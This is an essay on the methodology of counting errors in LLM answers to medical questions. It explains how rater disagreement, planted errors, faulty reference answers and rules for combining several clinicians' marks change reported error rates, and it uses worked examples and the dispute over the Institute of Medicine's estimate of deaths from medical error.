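The physicians' answers were the shortest. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers marked short ones as less correct because they were short, and that reading one sentence at a time removed this bias. That is plausible, but marking sentences separately can also hide real faults. Two sentences can each be true and still give conflicting advice about a dose, and a rater who judges each sentence alone can't tell what the answer leaves out.

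Raters took an average of 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence and 239 seconds to rate it as a whole. At that pace, one rater would need about 19 hours to rate 150 answers by sentence and 10 hours to rate them as a whole. To save time, Bologna and colleagues suggest rating only three sentences per answer, since ratings from three sentences correlated strongly (above 0.8) with ratings from six.

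Having raters read only three random sentences from each response is riskier when the aim is to count errors. If every response had eight sentences and exactly one was wrong, raters would find errors in only 37.5% of responses, although the true share is 100%. Researchers can correct the mean error count by multiplying it by 8/3, which restores the average of one error per response. There is no such simple correction for the share of responses with an error.

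A sensible compromise is to mark wrong statements sentence by sentence and omissions over the whole response. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation that does this, but with an LLM judge instead of clinicians, and reports separate averages for wrong statements and omissions. Raters agreed only weakly on risks in both columns, which suggests that they need more help with omissions than a choice of method can provide. Bologna and colleagues propose checklists of the risks an answer should mention.

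They also had each rater mark six answers a second time at the end of the study. When marking whole answers, raters gave the same verdict on correctness 97% of the time, but the same verdict on risks only 47%. Six answers are too few for a firm estimate, but the 47% figure suggests that some of the disagreement between raters comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

### Missed errors, false marks and planted errors

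Raters can miss a real error or make a false mark, which is a mark on something that is not an error by the standard adopted. Tired raters skim, and fluent, well-organised prose gives them little reason to slow down. Raters outside their specialty can make both mistakes. One question in Bologna and colleagues' collection was whether an acne drug could harm a baby if the patient became pregnant. A radiologist might miss outdated advice on that subject, or mark current advice as wrong because it is unfamiliar.

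Researchers can measure how often raters miss errors and how often they mark false ones by planting errors. They take responses that a panel has already checked and corrected, insert errors into some, such as a changed dose or a deleted warning, and mix them with the rest so that raters can't tell which are which. If a rater marks 14 of 20 planted errors, the rater's sensitivity is 70%. Marks on the untouched responses give an estimate of false marks, once the panel has confirmed that they aren't real errors it missed. Researchers then have to exclude the responses with planted errors from the average.

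Biro and colleagues published a test of this kind in 2025, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies. According to a summary from epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 physicians did not adequately address the errors. If that range covers each of the four errors, between 25% and 35% of the physicians caught each one.

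Those physicians were working through an inbox, not marking errors under written rules, and some may have noticed an error but decided it was not worth fixing. Raters who know they are looking for errors would probably find more. Four errors are also too few to represent the range of errors a model can make. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that one careful physician finds nearly every error. If raters missed even half of the errors, a reported 0.3 per response would be well below the true number. The later discussion of disagreement includes the calculation for correcting this.

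Other evidence suggests that detection varies greatly with the task. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. The review also suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. But according to Fox and colleagues, physicians in one of Biro and colleagues' planted-error studies caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

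Clinicians' experience may also affect which errors they catch. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each edited that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the false statement.

The same audit illustrates a way to check whether raters are wrongly marking omissions as errors. Six of the drafts left something out, so the researchers looked at the notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same patients. In 21 of those 36 notes (58%), the physician had left out the same item. A rater who marked these omissions as errors would be holding the drafts to a standard that most of the physicians' own notes did not meet.

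Planting an omission is harder than planting a wrong dose, because clinical notes often repeat facts. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts (56%). In most of the others, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Researchers who skip this check may record that a rater missed an omission that was not there. Awkward edits cause the opposite problem, because raters may notice the edit instead of the medical error.

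### When the reference answer is wrong

Giving raters a reference answer saves time and usually improves agreement, but an error in the reference can lead every rater who trusts it to make false marks. In ClinicalBench, which has 400 questions about 43 hospital patients, a computer program wrote most of the reference answers from the patients' notes, and a physician made 54 corrections. Stinard audited 120 of the questions and found only 44% of the reference answers fully correct. The two other physicians, who reviewed 100 items, judged between 61% and 64% of the references defective, so the result does not depend on one strict auditor.

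Most of the trouble came from the program systematically misreading phrases such as "history of" heart failure. It took them to mean that the condition had resolved, but doctors use them for a chronic condition that the patient still has. A model that correctly described the heart failure as current would therefore contradict the reference.

Stinard judged the model correct on 59% of the questions with a defective reference. Since 56% of references were defective, about a third of all the answers were correct but had a faulty reference, and a rater who deferred to the reference could have marked any of them as an error. A program that relied on the references, by looking for their keywords in the model's answers, agreed with the physician on only 54% of items. It was too strict in 40% of cases and too lenient in 5%. Faulty references explain only part of this disagreement, because matching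 keywords is a crude way to judge an answer.

ClinicalBench is probably an extreme case, because a program wrote the references. But Fox and colleagues also found serious discrepancies in notes that clinicians had written, and graded 345 of the 1,030 in one collection as critical. Raters should therefore be able to mark the reference as wrong. A second clinician who doesn't know which model's answer led to the dispute can then settle it before anyone calculates the average.

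### What a publication should state

Yang and Ko found that five of the 71 studies they reviewed did not define the qualities that raters judged, and three did not adequately describe the raters. Studies also used "usefulness" to mean different things, such as relevance, completeness or clarity. Yang and Ko call for standard definitions, explicit criteria for judgement and guidance for raters.

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART are reporting guidelines from 2025. TRIPOD-LLM applies to studies of language models in health care generally, and CHART applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both ask researchers to identify the model, give the prompts and explain how they evaluated the output. Neither is specific to counting errors, so a publication that reports errors per response needs to include further details.

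| Step | What to state |
|---|---|
| Questions | Their source, how the researchers selected them, and the share of deliberately hard cases |
| Responses | Model version, date, instructions, search tools, length limits and responses per question |
| Raters | Number, specialty, experience, pay and any connection with the model's developer |
| Training | The full written rules, the pilot rounds and any later changes to the rules |
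| Blinding | What raters knew about the author, and how often they guessed correctly |
| Material | The records or reference answers that raters saw, and who had checked them |
| Marking | Whole answers or sentences, how many sentences, and which raters read which responses |
| Accuracy of raters | Planted errors caught, false marks on clean responses, and time spent per response |

Researchers should also publish the marks themselves wherever patient privacy allows, so that others can recalculate the average under a different rule. Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 earlier studies in which experts had judged medical answers. Four reported how far the experts agreed, and only one released the experts' ratings.

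## Combining several clinicians' marks into one figure

When several clinicians read the same responses, researchers have to decide how many clinicians must mark an error before it counts. In the earlier example of ten responses and three raters, that decision alone can change the result from 0.10 to 0.60 errors per response.

### Four rules for the same marks

The nine marks in the example refer to six different errors.

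| Response | Raters who marked the error | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 3 |
| 2 | A | 1 |
| 3, one error | C | 1 |
| 3, another error | C | 1 |
| 4 | A and B | 2 |
| 5 | C | 1 |

The plain mean counts marks, so an error that three raters marked adds three times as much as an error that one rater marked. The other rules count an error once if enough raters marked it, and they differ in how many raters are required. In the formulas below, n is again the number of responses and r the number of raters, and m is the number of raters who marked a given error.

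| Figure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean errors per response | (sum of m over all errors) / (n × r) | 9 / 30 = 0.30 |
| Distinct errors per response | (errors with m of at least 1) / n | 6 / 10 = 0.60 |
| Majority-confirmed errors per response | (errors with m above r/2) / n | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |
| Unanimous errors per response | (errors with m equal to r) / n | 1 / 10 = 0.10 |

With three raters, the mean is exactly the average of the other three figures: (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.30. An error marked by all three raters appears in all three counts, one marked by two raters appears in two, and one marked by a single rater appears only in the count of distinct errors. The three counts therefore add up to the total of nine marks.

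The share of responses with an error also depends on the rule. It is 50% if a mark from any rater is enough, 20% if a majority must agree and 10% if all three must. A majority can mean that at least two raters marked the same error, or that at least two marked any error in the response. If A marks a wrong dose, B marks a missing warning and C marks nothing, the response has an error only under the second meaning. Both meanings give 20% in the example, but they could give different figures in a larger study.

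Every rule except the plain mean also needs somebody to decide which marks refer to the same error. If that person decided that A and B had marked different errors in response 4, distinct errors would rise to 0.70 per response, majority-confirmed errors would fall to 0.10, and the mean would stay at 0.30.

The rules can differ far more on real data. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), Forster, Taljaard and colleagues gave 30 physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had poor outcomes after leaving hospital. Each physician judged whether medical care had caused the outcome.

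| Rule | Share of cases caused by medical care |
|---|---|
| Any of the 30 physicians says so | 97.8% |
| Average over the physicians | 39.7% |
| A majority says so | 34.8% |
| All 30 say so | 0% |

These physicians were judging causes rather than looking for errors in a text. They also came from different institutions and had no chance to compare their judgements, so a closely supervised panel would probably show a smaller spread.

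### Two tables with the same average

An average of 0.33 errors per response from three raters can come from disagreement or from errors that all three see. Suppose three raters read nine responses in each of two studies, X and Y. In study X, every response gets one mark from one rater. In study Y, all three raters agree on one error in each of the first three responses and find nothing in the other six. Each study has nine marks across 27 readings, an average of 0.33.

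| Response | X: rater A | X: rater B | X: rater C | Y: rater A | Y: rater B | Y: rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3, each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 6, each | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to 9, each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean per response | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both studies have nine marks in 27 readings, so a reader cannot tell from the average alone which table it came from. Publishing separate summary figures for each rater would not help, because every rater in both studies averages 0.33 errors per response and finds an error in 33% of responses. Only comparing the raters response by response shows the difference.

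| Figure | Study X | Study Y |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct errors per response | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Majority-confirmed errors per response | 0 | 0.33 |
| Responses in which any rater marked an error | 100% | 33% |
| Kappa for each pair of raters | −0.5 | 1 |

(A negative kappa means that the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.)

A hospital would want to respond differently to these two results. In study X, the model may be leaving out a caution that one doctor in three would want. In study Y, a third of its answers may contain an error as obvious as a tenfold overdose. A paper can remove the ambiguity by stating how many errors were marked by one rater, by two and by all three. For the ten-response example those numbers are four, one and one, which are enough to recalculate every per-response figure above.

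Real marks can look much more like study X than study Y. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, divided chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections into short sections. At least two readers, drawn from medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers, checked each of the 1,741 sections that made a factual claim. Readers disagreed about 402 sections and unanimously found an error in only 6. At least one reader therefore found an error in 23% of the sections, while all of a section's readers found one in 0.3%. Some sections had more readers, which made unanimity harder to reach on them.

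### What happens as raters are added

Suppose every response contains one debatable statement, and each clinician independently has a 30% chance of marking it as an error. With r raters, the chance that at least one marks it is 1 − 0.7<sup>r</sup>, and the chance that all of them do is 0.3<sup>r</sup>. The expected figures per response are as follows.

| Raters | Mean | Distinct | Majority-confirmed | Unanimous |
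|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.10 | less than 0.001 |

Adding a rater can raise the count of distinct errors but can't lower it. Some of the rise comes from real errors that the others missed and some from the new rater's false marks, and the total does not show how much comes from each. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare distinct errors between studies with different numbers of raters. The 2.91 errors per summary in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, for instance, are distinct errors from two reviewers, and a third could have raised that figure but not lowered it.

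As raters are added, the number of errors marked by all of them can only fall or stay the same, because each new rater may disagree. Wu and colleagues placed an action in their most serious category of harm only if all three physicians rated its potential harm as severe. Otherwise, the action dropped to the next category down. They chose this rule because judgements of severe harm vary a good deal. It stops one unusually worried physician from inflating the count, but it also means that adding a fourth physician could not have raised the count.

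As more clinicians are added, the majority-confirmed figure approaches the number of errors that more than half of such clinicians would mark. In the table it approaches zero, because only 30% of clinicians object to each statement. If 70% objected, it would approach one error per response. With only two raters, "more than half" means both, so majority-confirmed and unanimous errors are the same.

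A majority is also an arbitrary threshold. Forster and colleagues used the pattern of agreement among their 30 physicians to estimate the probability that medical care had caused an outcome, given how many physicians said it had. With three physicians of average accuracy, two positive verdicts were enough for 75% certainty, but 95% certainty required all three. With 30 physicians, 13 positive verdicts gave a probability of 93%, yet a majority rule would reject that case. These probabilities are a rough guide at best, because they assume that all the physicians were equally accurate, which they clearly were not.

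As raters are added, the mean settles on the number of marks that an average clinician of the kind hired would make, without tending to rise or fall. Any one of the 30 physicians alone would have attributed between 7% and 68% of the cases to medical care. Their average of 39.7% depends much less on which physicians happened to be hired. But if such physicians are generally too quick to blame medical care, hiring more of them will not correct the figure.

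### Discussion between raters

Many researchers ask raters who disagree to talk and then rate again. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016) reports agreement before and after this step. Three physicians, working in pairs, judged whether medical care had caused each of 369 health problems that patients reported a month after leaving a Canadian hospital. They first judged each case independently, then met to discuss the ones they disagreed on.

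| Pair of reviewers | Cases | Agreement before | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 96 | 65.3% | 0.30 | 87.3% | 0.62 |
| 2 and 3 | 103 | 75.2% | 0.33 | 85.5% | 0.76 |
| 1 and 3 | 170 | 52.4% | 0.14 | 85.2% | 0.67 |

Kappa at least doubled for every pair, but the later values do not measure independent agreement. By then, each physician knew the other's verdict and reasons, and the purpose of the meeting was to agree. Kappa rises equally whether one physician pointed out a fact that the other had overlooked or one of them simply gave way.

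The ten-response example shows how little can be learned from a kappa calculated after discussion. Before any discussion, A and C have a kappa of 0.05. If they meet and each accepts everything the other marked, both end up with six errors, or 0.60 per response. If each instead withdraws every mark that the other did not make, both end up with one error, or 0.10 per response. Their kappa is 1 in either case.

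How the physicians settled disputes also affected the rate in the Canadian study. After rating again, both members of a pair confidently attributed 21 of the 369 problems (5.7%) to medical care. A third reviewer then ruled on 30 cases still in dispute, which brought the final count to 29 (7.9%).

To find out whether discussion makes a verdict more dependable, researchers need a second panel that discusses the same material separately. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises several such comparisons from peer review. Discussion increased agreement within each group but not between groups, and often moved the groups further apart. The paper's own trial, with 1,544 papers submitted to a conference, found no evidence that reviewers followed whoever spoke first.

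Results from medical imaging are more encouraging. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* compared two panels of radiologists reading chest X-rays. The panels' majority votes often differed on several major findings. When the radiologists discussed their disagreements, usually for no more than two rounds, agreement between the panels improved for most findings. A radiologist who has missed a faint fracture can look again once a colleague points it out. Discussion probably also helps when a rater has overlooked a wrong dose, but it probably helps less when two clinicians disagree about how much advice a good answer should contain.

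### Adjudication by another person

Researchers can also send disagreements to an adjudicator, who makes the final decision. There is no standard procedure. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets that researchers had used to test software for reading eye images. One person had labelled the images in 17% of them, two people in 26% and three or more in 25%; for the rest, the number was unspecified. Some teams settled disputes by discussion or majority vote, others by repeated review, and others by asking a senior clinician.

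An adjudicator who sees the raters' ratings may be swayed by them. *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, an evaluation of answers about a hormonal cause of missed periods, avoided this. Three reviewers rated every answer independently, and a fourth settled the discrepancies without seeing the others' ratings or knowing which model had written the answer. Without those ratings, however, the fourth reviewer may overlook an error that one of the three had correctly found.

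Cecil and Freedman, by contrast, collected 834 sections for adjudication, mostly those on which readers disagreed or in which only an LLM judge had found an error. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers first assessed each section independently, then read the comments of whoever had objected to it. The experts found errors in about 84% of the sections, and the fact-checkers in about 75%. By these decisions, a typical first reader had found only about one error in five.

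That result is good evidence that a single reading misses many errors, but it probably exaggerates how many. The adjudicators had read comments arguing that something was wrong, and some changed their minds as a result. They also accepted faulty citations and missing information as errors, although the first readers had not been told to mark either.

Adjudication did not end the disagreement either. When a second medical expert assessed 114 of the sections, the two experts differed on 22 (19%). Pairs of fact-checkers differed on 66 of 203 (33%). In one analysis, Cecil and Freedman kept these splits as fractions, so a section scored 0.33 if one of three adjudicators saw an error. This produced another average in which a fraction can represent a disputed error.

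### Reviewing only the flagged answers

Researchers sometimes save clinicians' time by showing them only the answers that a computer has flagged as wrong. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, 2026) asked language models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Most answers were a single word or number, such as the side of a tumour. An automated grader compared them with answers an oncologist had prepared, and flagged 78 of the best model's answers. The same oncologist then reviewed those 78 without seeing the prepared answers.

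| Oncologist's verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 |
| Error without clinical significance | 15 |
| Clinically significant error | 48 |

The 48 significant errors are 2.9% of all 1,664 answers, or 0.029 per answer. The oncologist reviewed the grader's 78 flags and removed 30 from the count, but could not add errors from the 1,586 answers the grader had passed. If a prepared answer was wrong and the model made the same mistake, the grader passed the model's answer and the oncologist had no reason to look at it. The oncologist saw a few more answers in a separate check of 38 cases where rewording the question had changed whether the model's answer was right.

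The oncologist wrote the prepared answers twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% that did not match. This removed slips, but not mistakes that the oncologist made both times. It probably also made the test easier, because the questions that one specialist answers in two different ways are likely to be the difficult ones.

A random sample of the unflagged answers would show how much the review had missed. If a clinician read 200 of the 1,586 and found two significant errors, the estimate for all 1,586 would be about 16. Adding those to the 48 would raise the rate from 2.9% to 3.8%. The sample should go to a different clinician, since the oncologist who prepared the answers would probably accept the same mistakes again.

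The same one-sided check occurs in patient safety research. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewers discussed a death with an expert only if they thought it might have been avoidable. This suited the aim of reducing false positives, but the expert could not catch avoidable deaths that the first reviewer had missed.

Errors can be common among answers that annotators passed. When Cecil and Freedman applied their LLM judge to an existing collection of medical answers, medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the sections that the judge had flagged but the original annotators had passed. That figure is partly due to a broader definition of error than the original annotators used.

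### When to average and when to seek consensus

The plain mean is the simplest rule. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, for example, averages the scores that two experts gave independently. Nobody has to match marks or overrule a colleague, and a judgement held by only one clinician still affects the result. The expected value of the mean does not depend on the number of raters, which makes it easier to compare across studies that recruit similar clinicians.

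The weakness of averaging is that it does not settle whether a disputed mark is right. Suppose C's mark in response 5 concerns a dangerous drug interaction that A and B did not know about. The mean counts it as a third of an error, and a majority rule ignores it. If the three had discussed it, A and B might have looked up the interaction and agreed, and the error would have counted in full. If C was mistaken, discussion could have removed the mark, but the mean would still count it as a third of an error.

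Consensus is better for listing actual errors, for instance to correct a model or to decide whether a particular answer is dangerous. For an average that others will compare with later results, the mean of independent marks is safer, because a persuasive or senior rater can't shift it by winning arguments. Researchers can report both figures if they save the independent marks before any discussion, since nobody can recover those marks once the raters have talked.

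## How clinicians' disagreement changes the rate

How much disputed marks distort an average depends on how often clinicians disagree, what they disagree about and whether their mistakes cancel out.

### How much physicians disagree, and about what

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' verdicts on whether a model's response to a health question meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The verdicts came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases.

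Each verdict counts as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", and a statistical model divides the variance of these numbers into variance components, one for each source. If some physicians were generally much stricter than others, the physician component would be large.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The physician's general strictness | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
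| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences in physicians' general strictness hardly affect how often they disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual verdicts, the share of cases on which physicians disagreed changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to how individual physicians react to individual cases. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether responses meet a criterion. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree about it. That probability is about 0.22, so disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or 61%.

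The earlier table of ten responses has a similar pattern. A little under a fifth of the variance comes from differences between the responses, and the rest comes from how particular raters marked particular responses. The calculation detects no variance from the raters' general strictness. Rater C made twice as many marks as rater B, but that gap is small compared with their differences on individual responses.

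Some of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from the questions. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified the kind of uncertainty in each one.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high with missing context or ambiguous phrasing as with no uncertainty. True medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that physicians who agree that the evidence is unsettled can also agree that a good response would acknowledge it. But if a parent asks how much medicine to give a child and leaves out the child's weight, one physician may expect the model to ask for it and another may accept a general dose range.

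Researchers can reduce this kind of disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but probably not by much. The classification explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, and medical specialty and response length explain even less. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but HealthBench's data can't be used to measure how much, because no physician judged the same case twice.

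### Why kappa falls when errors are rare

Two raters can be equally careful with two models and still have a much lower kappa for the better model. This can happen, for example, when each rater marks 70% of the responses that contain a real error and 5% of those that don't, and the raters make their mistakes independently.

| True share of responses with an error | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
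| 30% | 81% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 87% | 0.37 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.14 |

The raters have the same skill in every row. As real errors become rarer, more of the raters' agreement is on sound responses, and kappa discounts that agreement. A larger share of their marks is also false, and two raters seldom put false marks on the same response. A low kappa for a good model is therefore weak evidence of careless rating.

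Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe this effect in their results in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*. Three medical students judged each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. When they judged whether an answer used the evidence in the hospital notes, 83% of verdicts were "yes". Pairs of students agreed 76.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.22.

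Philipp and colleagues report prevalence-adjusted kappa alongside ordinary kappa. This is the crude version described earlier, which treats both verdicts as equally likely by chance. In the table above, it would rise from about 0.6 to 0.8 while ordinary kappa fell from 0.48 to 0.14. Neither statistic gives the number of real errors the raters miss or the number of false marks they make, which together determine the error rate.

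### How mistakes by raters shift the average

Random mistakes don't always distort an average. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* explains that random mistakes in ratings on a continuous scale make an estimate less precise but do not shift it. Ratings that are too high offset those that are too low.

Yes-or-no verdicts on rare errors are different. A rater can misjudge a sound response only by marking it, and a good model produces far more sound responses than faulty ones. Even a small rate of false marks can therefore outnumber the real errors that the rater misses. For the share of responses with an error,

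observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-mark rate × (1 − true share).

Sensitivity here is the proportion of erroneous responses that the rater marks, and the false-mark rate is the proportion of sound responses that the rater marks. Suppose 2% of a model's 1,000 responses contain an error, and the rater has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-mark rate of 5%.

| | Responses | Responses marked |
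|---|---|---|
| With a real error | 20 | 14 |
| Sound | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 63 |

The researchers would report that 6.3% of responses contain an error, more than three times the true share. Only 14 of the 63 marked responses, about 22%, actually contain one.

The same rater would understate the error rate of a much worse model. If 30% of responses contained an error, the rater would mark 24.5% as having one. Missed errors and false marks cancel out only when about 14% of responses actually contain an error.

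This makes progress hard to see once a model makes few errors. If the true share fell from 2% to 1%, the observed share would fall only from 6.3% to 5.65%. A faultless model would still appear to make errors in 5% of its responses. The distortion can also differ between models if different panels rate them. *Impact of Measurement Error and Differential Misclassification*, a simulation of surgical quality ratings, concludes that differences in how hospitals record complications may matter as much as differences in the surgery itself.

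Researchers who know the rater's sensitivity and false-mark rate can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (observed share − false-mark rate) / (sensitivity − false-mark rate).

In the example, (0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.02, which recovers the 2%.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare, because it subtracts one number from another that is nearly equal. If the false-mark rate were assumed to be 4% instead of 5%, the estimated true share would be 3.5%. At 6% it would be 0.5%, and at 7% it would be negative. A test on 100 sound responses can't reliably distinguish these rates, since a rater whose real rate is 5% could easily mark three or seven of them.

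A similar formula works for the mean number of errors per response:

true mean = (observed mean − false marks per response) / sensitivity.

Suppose raters report 0.3 errors per response but find only half of the real ones. If every error they report is real, the true mean is 0.6. If 0.15 of the reported errors per response are false, the true mean is 0.3, because the false reports offset the missed errors. So evidence that raters miss errors is not enough to show that a published average is too low.

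Estimates from planted errors hold only for similar errors, since a rater who catches 70% of changed doses may catch far fewer missing warnings.

Counting a response as faulty only when a majority of three such raters mark it would help if they made their false marks independently. At least two would mark 78% of the faulty responses but only 0.7% of the sound ones, and the observed share would be 2.3%, close to the true 2%. In practice, false marks are less independent, because clinicians trained in the same habits may all mark the same acceptable variation.

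### Estimating unseen errors from overlap

Two raters' marks can give an estimate of how many errors both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals that they can't all catch. If B found two of the three errors that A found, B's sensitivity is apparently about two thirds. B found two errors in total, so the full number should be 2 / (2/3) = 3. In general,

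estimated number of errors = (errors found by the first rater × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

The ten responses in the earlier example give three very different answers.

| Raters | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

Together the three raters marked six distinct errors. The estimate from A and B is too low if all six are real, and the estimate from A and C is far too high if C's three unshared marks are false.

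The method assumes that the raters work independently, that every error is equally easy to find, that every mark is correct, and that researchers can tell when two marks refer to the same error. All of these assumptions are doubtful for medical responses. A tenfold overdose is easier to spot than an outdated recommendation, so two raters will both find the overdoses and miss the outdated advice. Their marks then overlap heavily, and the formula gives a low estimate of the errors still to be found. Omissions are a further problem because there may be no agreed number of them to estimate.

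False marks push the estimate the other way, and the effect can be very large when errors are rare. In the example of 1,000 responses, two independent raters would each mark 63 responses, with about 12 marked by both. The formula would then give an estimate of 324 responses containing an error, when the true number is 20.

Hospital record reviews can provide the data that the formula needs. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital committee reviewed the records of 50 patients who had died, then reviewed them again without access to its earlier conclusions. It found 25 adverse events (harm caused by care) in the first review and 28 in the second, and 22 of these were found both times. The formula gives a total of about 32 events, only one more than the 31 that the committee found across both reviews.

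That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the same committee did both reviews, and in 31 of the 50 cases the same specialist examined the record both times. The committee could easily have missed the same event twice if it tended to overlook events of that kind. Klein and colleagues themselves say there is no evidence that such reviews detect every adverse event.

### The dispute over deaths from medical error

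Researchers argued about unreliable judgements and inflated error rates long before anyone counted the errors of language models. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients in the United States each year, based on two studies in which physicians reviewed patients' records. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review published the next year, pointed out that nobody had formally assessed how reliably physicians judged whether harm was preventable.

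Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of that question in 2001. In it, 14 internists made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American military veterans. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), a news summary, gives the main results, and Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) gives the exact figure in the first row.

| Judgement | Share of deaths |
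|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable with the best care | 22.7% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6.0% |
| Patient would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health, after adjustment for variation between reviews | 0.5% |

According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, in almost every case where one reviewer blamed a death on an error, most of the others did not. Newspapers reported a new national estimate of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year from medical errors.

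The rate fell from 6.0% to 0.5% for two reasons. Hayward and Hofer adjusted for variation between reviews, and they also left out the many preventable deaths of patients who would have died soon anyway. These figures don't show how much of the fall was due to disagreement.

Lucian Leape, who had worked on both the Institute of Medicine's report and one of the studies behind it, replied in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He first objected on ethical grounds, calling it indefensible to suggest that an error counts for less because the patient was going to die anyway. He also thought the argument over numbers distracted from the causes of errors, writing, "We do not make hospitals safer by counting bodies." Hayward agreed that a poor prognosis does not make an error unimportant. The ethical objection applies to the three-month condition but does not affect whether unreliable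 reviews inflate a rate.

Leape's objections to the sample are harder to dismiss. The patients were mostly elderly veterans, and 49 of the 111 deaths had only one review, so those deaths gave no direct evidence of disagreement. Hayward and Hofer also did not assign the multiple reviews at random. Leape argued that 6% of 111 deaths is only seven patients, too few to conclude how many would have lived. However, the high ratings did not correspond to seven deaths that the reviewers agreed were preventable.

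Leape called the study's statistics "tortured" but acknowledged that he was not qualified to judge them, and relied on two Harvard statisticians. They objected to the way the study converted its results back from a logarithmic scale, and to confidence intervals that ignored variation between patients and between reviewers. Leape also suspected that many reviewers wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that errors were less deadly than the public had been told. Hayward answered that he and Hofer had begun the study long before the 1999 report appeared.

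Leape argued that the new data confirmed the earlier Harvard study's estimate, because 6% is close to that study's 8%. But both studies relied on physicians' unreliable judgements of a fairly rare event. If that method inflates rates, it would have inflated both, and their agreement would not show that either was right.

In a larger test soon afterward, Thomas and colleagues (2002) obtained three independent reviews of each of 500 medical records. Agreement between reviewers (kappa) was about 0.40 on whether an adverse event had occurred and about 0.2 on whether negligence had caused one. The rates varied substantially with the counting rule, which set how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* reported that the national number of deaths could be anywhere from 50% lower to 30%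 higher than the Institute's figure.

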